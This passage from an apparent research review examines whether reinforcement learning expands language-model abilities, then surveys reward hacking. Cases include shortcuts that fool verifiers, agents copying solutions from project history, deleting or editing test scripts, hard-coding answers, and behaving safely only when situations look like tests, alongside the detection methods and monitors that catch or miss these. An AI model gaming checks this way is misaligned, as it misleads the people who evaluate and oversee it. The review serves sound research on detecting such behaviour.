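Yuan and colleagues argue that curves converge on common benchmarks because the base model can already solve most of the problems, so training can add little. Two other experiments support their finding that models learn to combine skills when the rewarded tasks require it. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of maths skills, with each skill practised separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but seldom solved problems that needed both, and their accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on separate skills doesn't reliably carry over to combined tasks, whereas practice on combined tasks improves performance on both.

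It is less clear that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has seen no examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small modular arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had earlier seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

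The models' different starting points may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so it earned some reward from the beginning. A model with no practice at chaining would hardly ever complete a chain of three to five parts. The results in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this explanation. On strings with four nested functions, scores stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. A supervised warm-up on combined problems brought scores to 40–48%, depending on the set of functions, and reinforcement learning then raised them to 50–61%.

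*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the order in which such combinations appear. In its puzzle, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Models learned balanced expressions like (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and kept failing on those nested to the right, like a − (b × (c + d)). They also solved puzzles with more numbers than in training, and puzzles with expression shapes that training had not included. This makes sense if the models were reusing parts of solutions, but is hard to explain if training only made complete, familiar solutions more frequent.

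### Agents that act over many turns

An agent that uses tools almost always has to combine steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, it must first identify the director and then look up that person. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't help much. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of interaction each.

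In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained it with reinforcement learning on 200 questions. They then tested it on 100 questions that each needed two dependent searches, allowing 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds per attempt. The trained model solved 81 questions and the base model 77. The trained model solved five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A third model, trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions, solved 73. With a single attempt, the base model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% against 33.5%. This is the reverse of the mathematics results, in which the trained model led with one attempt and the base model led with many.

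The gain over the base model is weak evidence on its own. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. A question that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts also has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. The comparison with the imitating model is stronger evidence. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating model missed, and missed one that the imitating model solved. If those two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

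Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which training shifts probability towards strategies that more often lead to a correct answer. Both the base and the trained model stopped benefiting from extra rounds after two searches, and their searches were similar. Zhai and colleagues claim that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but they agree with Yue and colleagues that the base model already had the underlying strategies.

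In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved a wider range of tasks than they had before that training. They tested the models on four interactive benchmarks, which included programming and database queries. The trained models' advantage held as the number of attempts per task (k) grew, but it shrank when the agents had few turns, and on some tasks it reversed.

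They then compared the next actions that the base and trained versions of a 4B model chose in identical situations. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the situations in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained version finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the base model, which suggests that much of what training added was the ability to recover from mistakes.

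A small improvement of this kind can look like a new ability. Suppose a task has 200 steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the attempt. The model completes about one attempt in 28,500, so it has a 0.2% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If training teaches it to repair half of its mistakes, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time, and that chance rises to 33%. Judged by pass@64, the trained model would seem able to do the task and the base model would not, although they differ by only 2.5 percentage points on each step. On long tasks, greater reliability at each step can itself extend what a model is able to do.

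Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in their models' probabilities on a set of command-line tasks. The base model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. But the trained model's complete successful runs were vastly more likely under the trained model than under the base model, with a log-likelihood ratio of around 228. This doesn't prove that the base model couldn't do the tasks, because the ratio covers only those particular runs and the base model may have had other ways to succeed.

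### Mazes the base model never solved

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, report the starkest difference. They showed pictures of mazes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text, and asked for a list of moves. Training used mazes with paths of up to five steps. These are the results after 1,024 attempts per maze:

| Steps in the path | Base model, one attempt | Trained model, one attempt | Base model, 1,024 attempts | Trained model, 1,024 attempts |
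|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 74.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 61.1% | 69% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 29.9% | 17% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 41% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 14% |
| 8 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model initially solved no five-step mazes, so a reward for complete solutions alone could not have started its learning there. Shen and colleagues gave partial credit for every correct move before the first mistake, which let the model learn the beginning of a path before it had finished one. It also solved some shorter mazes.

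The base model's zero scores are poor evidence that the mazes were difficult, because random guessing would have done better. With four possible moves, a random five-step path has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. A program that guessed random paths of the right length would solve about 63% of the five-step mazes within 1,024 attempts, while the base model solved none. Even on one-step mazes, the base model's 26.3% is close to the 25% expected by chance. Shen and colleagues describe its attempts as varied but invalid.

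The results on longer mazes are also less impressive when compared with random guessing. The trained model solved 41% of six-step mazes and 14% of seven-step ones in 1,024 attempts, while random guessing would solve about 22% and 6%. Its accuracy on a single attempt is more convincing, at 61.1% on two-step mazes, where chance gives about 6%. The model did learn to read short mazes, but its accuracy fell once paths were slightly longer than any in its training.

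### Scores that rise under random rewards

If reward only brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be correct. Researchers tested this with "spurious" rewards, which are not given for good reasoning. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard benchmarks even when the rewards were random, depended only on the format of the answer, or favoured wrong answers.

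*Checking the Checkers* recounts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

This is surprising because a reward decided by a coin toss should push each kind of output up about as often as down. One proposed explanation is clipping, a common rule that limits how much one update can change a probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the rule never restricts its rise. Clipping may therefore reinforce what the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style like computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.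 But other researchers calculate that the effect is too small to account for the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

Another explanation is contamination, where the model has already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training with meaningless rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

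Contamination can't easily explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint on prompts with a standard maths instruction followed by random tokens instead of a question, and rewarded its outputs at random. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction led to very different results. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly. Since the training prompts contained no questions to recall, the model may have picked up a habit of setting out its reasoning and stating a final answer in the expected form.

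*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unresolved because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping rules. Still, a rise in accuracy on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the reward taught a skill, unless a run with random rewards fails to produce the same rise.

Contamination also affects the pass@k debate. A base model that has memorised an answer will probably produce it at least once in a thousand attempts, which would raise its pass@k curve without showing that it can reason.

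### What pass@k can settle

A language model gives nearly every possible text some small probability, so with enough attempts almost any model would appear to have almost any skill when measured by pass@k. The results therefore depend on the number of attempts. If a model fails 1,024 times, its true success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it may not be zero. A claim that training took a model "beyond" its base model means that the success rate rose from below such a limit to above it.

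Pass@k also counts a problem as solved when the model can't tell which of its attempts was right. That is good enough in programming if reliable tests can pick out the working solution, but much less useful for a medical question or a legal argument, where somebody would have to read all 128 answers. If having a skill requires reliable success, as it does on Harding and Sharadin's account, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has not demonstrated the skill. Training that raises this to 60% may have supplied something that was missing, even if pass@128 doesn't rise. The skill may instead have been latent, and a better prompt would have brought it out. Yue and colleagues' curves don't rule out this second possibility, because they gave their base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison fair.

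These studies support the view that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes or partial credit to get started. It can then teach a model to combine skills in ways the base model almost never completes successfully. On familiar single-answer problems that the base model already solves sometimes, reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable.

It is uncertain whether the same balance holds for frontier systems. Wen and colleagues point out that the cost of training has kept most studies to models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Many of these studies use the Qwen2.5 family, whose pretraining data is unknown and, in the case of Qwen2.5-Math, probably includes test problems. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids that problem by using an artificial grammar and known pretraining data, but this takes it even further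 from frontier systems. To repeat the comparison on the strongest models, outside researchers would need the base models, which developers usually keep private.

Larger scale could favor either answer. A larger base model may already have more skills for training to make reliable. But frontier developers can also train for longer, on harder tasks, with tools and many turns, which are the conditions where trained models have solved a wider range of problems. They can also repeat the process. After training on problems with two nested functions, Yuan and colleagues' model solved problems with three about a quarter of the time, which is often enough for it to earn reward on them in a further round. Many such rounds might take a model far beyond its base model, even if each one only strengthens something the model sometimes gets right. The experiments on small open models don't follow that process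 far enough to show where it stops.

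## Shortcuts that pass automatic checks, and the tests that expose them

Counting a model's successes, whether over one attempt or a thousand, measures a skill only if the check rejects answers that don't use it. When a shortcut can pass, researchers need another check that accepts answers that use the skill and rejects those that use the shortcut. Helff and colleagues' train puzzles are the clearest example.

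### Renaming the trains

The goal of the train puzzles is to find a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", but an ordinary verifier also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name.

Helff and colleagues call their second check of the same answer, with every train and car renamed, isomorphic perturbation testing. Two puzzles are isomorphic if they have the same structure and differ only in what their objects are called. Suppose train0 has a red car and heads east. Its new name is t1, but its car is still red and it still heads east. The rule about red cars therefore picks out t1, while the list mentions only train0, which no longer exists. If φ is the renaming, an answer y to puzzle x is a shortcut when

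$$V(x, y) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad V(\varphi(x), y) = 0$$

The method needs nothing from the model except its answer, so it works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are private.

Some shortcuts looked more like rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 answered that a train is eastbound if it has any of several cars, which it then listed individually. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to hide what they are doing. That is possible, but a model that has learned to write its answers as rules might give the same answer without trying to hide anything.

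Renaming exposes only answers that depend on names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train in full, including the colour and length of every car. Those descriptions would still pass after renaming, even though they capture no general pattern, and only a test on new trains would expose them.

### Which models took the shortcut

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. The other models together produced 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini, which has adjustable reasoning effort, produced 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

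On the five hardest levels, the shortcuts would have changed the ranking of the models. The last column adds the real rules and the shortcuts together, which gives the score that an ordinary verifier would report:

| Model | Found a real rule | Took the shortcut | Passes an ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
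| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5-nano ranks first in the table on the ordinary score, well ahead of GPT-5, but it found a real rule for only 3% of these puzzles.

More thinking made GPT-5-mini both better at the task and more likely to take the shortcut of listing the trains. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the shortcut, since GPT-4o failed nearly all of the hardest puzzles without ever taking it.

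The zeros make the link to RLVR look more certain than it is. GPT-5-nano produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, including nearly all of those on the easier levels. Two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR produced none, while Olmo 3.1, which had a longer period of RLVR, produced 13. OpenAI doesn't publish full details of its training, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of its models had used RLVR.

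### Changing only the verifier

To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward from the ordinary verifier and the other from the verifier that renames the objects. Everything else was the same, and they recorded both verifiers' scores for each copy.

In the run with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, where the maximum score was 10. In the run with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed close to zero.

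This is good evidence that the ordinary verifier caused the shortcuts, because nothing else differed between the runs. Since the score on renamed puzzles levelled off but didn't fall, the model may have used the shortcut mostly on puzzles it couldn't solve anyway. But the experiment covers one small model, one run with each verifier and one kind of puzzle. Helff and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same thing happens in other domains, such as mathematical or causal reasoning.

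A flawed verifier doesn't always have this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a similar comparison on 250 short programming tasks. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and five times with a larger set of about 105 per task. The main analyses were registered in advance.

The weaker tests inflated the recorded reward by about 8 points. But on new problems, the model trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.2 points ahead, and according to the analysis, the true difference was unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. The share of wrong programs that earned reward stayed roughly level from the first steps. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests and found that about 48% had real bugs. The rest failed because of quirks in the tests. The untrained model already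 made the same mistakes. The main results were similar for two other small models.

The two experiments' results probably differ because one shortcut works more widely than the other. Listing the trains earns reward on every puzzle, so every puzzle reinforces the habit. A program with a particular bug passes the weak tests for one task but doesn't help on the next, so training has no general strategy to reinforce.

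### Hidden tests, judges and file edits

Renaming works for the train puzzles because the names are obviously irrelevant. Most programming tasks have no feature so easy to change, so researchers need other ways to catch shortcuts. Gabor and colleagues compared three methods on their EvilGenie benchmark. They hid up to 30% of each problem's tests from the agent, asked language models to judge the finished code, and checked for changes to the test files. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

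Fourteen programs from Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristics that worked on only part of the range. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

Hidden tests also missed some shortcuts, including the three Claude heuristics mentioned earlier. When Claude Code hard-coded answers, it usually stored only a few and failed some visible tests too, so the program looked like an ordinary failure.

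The judges did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human reviewers every time, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added little to what the judges already caught.

However, the comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases, too few to rank the better judges. The reviewers also read few of the programs that no method had flagged, so a shortcut that all three methods missed would probably not appear in the results. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges much less reliable on larger software projects.

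Monitoring the test files raised alarms but caught no incorrect programs. Gemini CLI deleted the test script on several problems, but only after its program had passed, and Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to clean up when it finished. It also edited the script once, removing a time limit among other changes, and they counted this as reward hacking even though the submitted program was correct.

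Hidden tests may have added so little because they came from the same pool as the visible ones and shared its gaps. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of hidden test for 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The written specification requires the combinations to work, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

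Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points for those with over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. But a database whose features work separately but fail when combined may just be unfinished. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from a lack of skill. The hidden tests show that a program doesn't meet the specification, but somebody still has to read the code to find out why.

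### Correct programs that the model copied

Even a perfect set of tests can't detect that an agent copied a correct solution, because the copied program works. The score then misrepresents the agent's ability, and only a record of the agent's actions can reveal the copying.

Agents take such shortcuts in ordinary training. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to fix or write software but instead found finished solutions in the project's saved history or in leftover copies of the code. The developers saw this in training and on standard benchmarks, and removed the material they had identified.

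In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 3,810 successful attempts at tasks from five benchmarks. A program first scanned the record of each attempt for warning signs, such as a search through a project's history. A language model then judged whether the agent had earned its pass, and another model challenged the verdict. The researchers counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent had got around the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this affected its grade or was meant to. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 records by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on all 31.

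On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, violations rose steeply and then fell. The figures give the share of passed tasks on which at least one successful attempt involved a violation:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

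In many of these violations, the model found the reference solution in the project's history. The rates were much lower on some other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13%.

Little of the recent fall comes from tasks dropping out of the count, which can happen when a model stops copying a solution and fails the task. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%. Differences in the models' opportunities to commit violations are harder to rule out, because Luo and colleagues used records from existing evaluations and hadn't made sure that every model had the same access to project histories and the internet.

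### Whether reinforcement learning makes shortcuts more common

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as tracing a fault through a large set of computer logs, that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. An agent might find the answers in a nearby file that the task never mentioned, or skip a required step and make up its result. A program recorded every file the agent opened or changed, and the grader recalculated the correct answers somewhere the agent couldn't reach, so a run could count as both correct and dishonest. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones by hand and found three false alarms and no missed cases.

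The most informative comparison is between two models DeepSeek built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating good answers, took shortcuts 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, took them 13.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 10.0–18.5%).

The gap is clearly real, but its cause is less certain. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all of their training after the base model, not only in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 may have learned to work honestly from examples of good answers, which R1-Zero never had. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to high rates of shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included reinforcement learning, took none on the standard tasks.

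Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on these versions. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%. A rise as small as Claude's, from a rate near zero, could be chance, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates would rise by chance.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had the opposite experience when it tried to produce reward hacking on purpose. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw across their verifiers. Each problem came with a hint that could be used to work out the flaw. A secure verifier ran alongside the flawed one, so a program that passed only the flawed verifier was a possible hack.

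The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. The small rise in measured exploitation was partly false, because some programs that didn't exploit the flaws had bugs that only the secure verifier caught.

Their next experiment helps to explain why. They fine-tuned several models on worked examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Qwen was about as able to find the flaws as GPT-OSS-20b but less inclined to do so. When a model seldom tries exploits,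 reinforcement learning has few to reward.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that a few examples of cheating can make a model inclined to cheat. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but they could also alter the problem or the test that checked the answer. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then took the models that had stayed honest and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed too. They made up about 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200 in all. After the imitation training, the models still hardly ever cheated. During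 reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak cheating rates of 80–90%. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, and some of the smaller models cheated only occasionally.

To test whether the proportion of cheating mattered, Khalifa and colleagues also trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Models trained on the 5% set began to cheat later than those trained on the other sets, and two of the three also cheated less in the end. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been trained on such examples, disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned from reward alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

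So whether reinforcement learning produces shortcuts depends heavily on what the model already tends to do. Thaman's result and EleutherAI's are therefore compatible, and a result from one family of models may not hold for another.

A model's first shortcuts may not be deliberate. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* followed GPT-OSS-20b as it learned exploits through fine-tuning on examples. The researchers searched the reasoning behind each exploit for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits had no such words in their reasoning, and the model seemed to be solving the problem normally and to have fooled the verifier by accident. At a later checkpoint, only 32 of 192 exploits lacked such words. Reinforcement learning might similarly reward accidental exploits until the model produces them on purpose, but the experiment didn't test that.

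### Whether shortcut-taking becomes a general habit

A model that cheats on some tasks could have learned a few specific tricks or a broader tendency to cheat. Researchers can tell the two apart only by testing it on tasks it didn't train on, preferably ones where the old tricks don't work.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on coding tasks with many different flaws. They never told the models about the flaws, but both models learned to exploit them. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before exploiting a flaw, while Kimi never wrote anything so explicit.

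Yudelson and Ivanov tried to design one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them. Both models still found such a trick, but it didn't become their main method.

Both models also tried to cheat much more often than before on several tests unlike their training, including a chess game against a powerful program. When asked to speed up a calculation, the trained model found shortcuts the researchers hadn't expected.

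But the habit spread unevenly. The models missed some flaws that closely resembled ones from training. They often tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed. In a maze task, a model could have found the file that calculated its reward and seen how to exploit it. It seldom looked, but it exploited the file the few times it found it.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to get reward. They argue that such a drive should have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever there was a score to gain. But a model with that drive would produce the same uneven results if it was bad at finding ways to get reward. The training may have contributed to this, since its small penalty for long answers could discourage exploration. Yudelson and Ivanov accept that limited ability may partly explain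 the results, and that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a model that seeks reward more consistently.

Yudelson and Ivanov also tested for wider misconduct, such as sabotage or helping people with malicious aims, and found almost no change. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, models that learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in these ways. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to reproduce that result by adding a prompt during training that called reward hacking terrible and evil. Cheating fell for a while and then returned, and the model never mentioned the prompt, but the wider misconduct still didn't appear.

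A later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), used some of the same training tasks and measured more precisely how far the habit spreads. It trained the smaller GPT-OSS-20b and tested it on coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating. After training, the model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on short contest-style problems, but only slightly on repairs to real software projects and on single-question tasks that were mostly about text.

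Training in good behavior also carried over only partly. Khursheed and colleagues gave some versions of the model extra training to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, but on the text tasks they cheated about half as often as the model without this training. The researchers then also rewarded the model for following the rules during the coding training, with ordinary questions making up about a quarter of each step. This didn't reduce cheating in code.

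Most of this work concerns programming, but *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies four small "vulnerability games" with other kinds of flaw. In these games, models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to copy text that raised an automatic score, to alter a score they had access to, and to overstate their confidence in their answers. These habits carried over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways", according to the abstract. They also passed from a capable model to others that learned from its outputs, much as o4-mini's cheating did in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

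In several cases, habits that models learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than habits they learned by imitation. Models' ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or even improved while they learned to exploit a flaw in the automatic checks, so a developer watching only those scores would have had no reason to look for the problem.

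## Right answers and good grades without sound reasoning

Many mathematics and science problems have a single right answer, so the verifier only compares the model's final answer with a stored one. To solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a model can apply the quadratic formula, try whole numbers until two fit, or recall the answer from a similar exercise. All three methods can produce the correct answer, 2 and 3, so each output gets a reward of 1 and training reinforces them equally. If the equation changes to x² − 5x + 5 = 0, trying whole numbers fails because the roots aren't whole numbers, but the formula still works.

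Rewarding the final answer also encourages a model to guess when it is stuck, because a wrong guess scores 0, the same as giving up, and a right guess scores 1.

### How often right answers come from shortcuts

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for right answers reached without sound reasoning in 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from contests and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level questions. The researchers call a solution hacked if, at an essential step, a search, a guess or a remembered result replaces the reasoning the problem is supposed to test.

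In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed the 81%, but never ruled out thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

Other cases are more debatable. One model was asked to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product, looked for primes nearby, and multiplied them until the result matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right. The search is a shortcut only if the problem was meant to test something other than finding the primes.

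To measure how common this is, experts with PhDs labelled 300 of the solutions without knowing where they came from. A panel of three models then audited the whole set by majority vote, without seeing the reference answers. On the experts' sample, the panel caught 61% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones.

| Model | Right answers | Share of those that the panel judged hacked | Right and not hacked |
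|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Without the hacked answers, GPT-5.5 drops from first place to third, Kimi-K3 takes the lead, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second. Gemini's rise may be partly due to the voting rule. The judges were Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and no model judged its own work. Flagging a Gemini solution therefore required votes from both of the other judges, while flagging a Kimi or GPT-5.5 solution required votes from any two of the three.

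Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly reported. That was true in the experts' sample, where over a third of the solutions were hacked. With the same error rates, the panel would overcount hacks in any group where fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacked, because there would be more clean solutions to flag by mistake. A correction based on an earlier version of the audit raised the estimates in all three subjects. The overall rate is still more likely to be a lower bound than the rate for a model that seldom hacks.

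Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to HLE problems. Some weaker models were tested only on the two harder sets, which exaggerates the rise. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest version of this prompt, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were right and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So when the models weren't allowed to use a shortcut, they mostly gave up instead of finding a proper derivation. The strict prompt also made them give up on some problems they could have solved, especially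 in physics. A milder version cut the hack rate from 22.3% to 12.6% and left the overall share of right and properly derived answers about the same, though in physics that share fell from 26.7% to 22.9%.

Ren and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on final answers taught the models to work this way, but they didn't test this by training a model. Their comparison of successive model versions gives the idea mixed support at best. The hack rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. It also fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. Later training may have discouraged shortcuts, or the newer models may get stuck less often.

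### Answers available before the reasoning

A model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning because it already had the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on final answers and examined solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Some were coincidences, like cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, a confused derivation jumped to the correct result without justification, which they call a miracle step.

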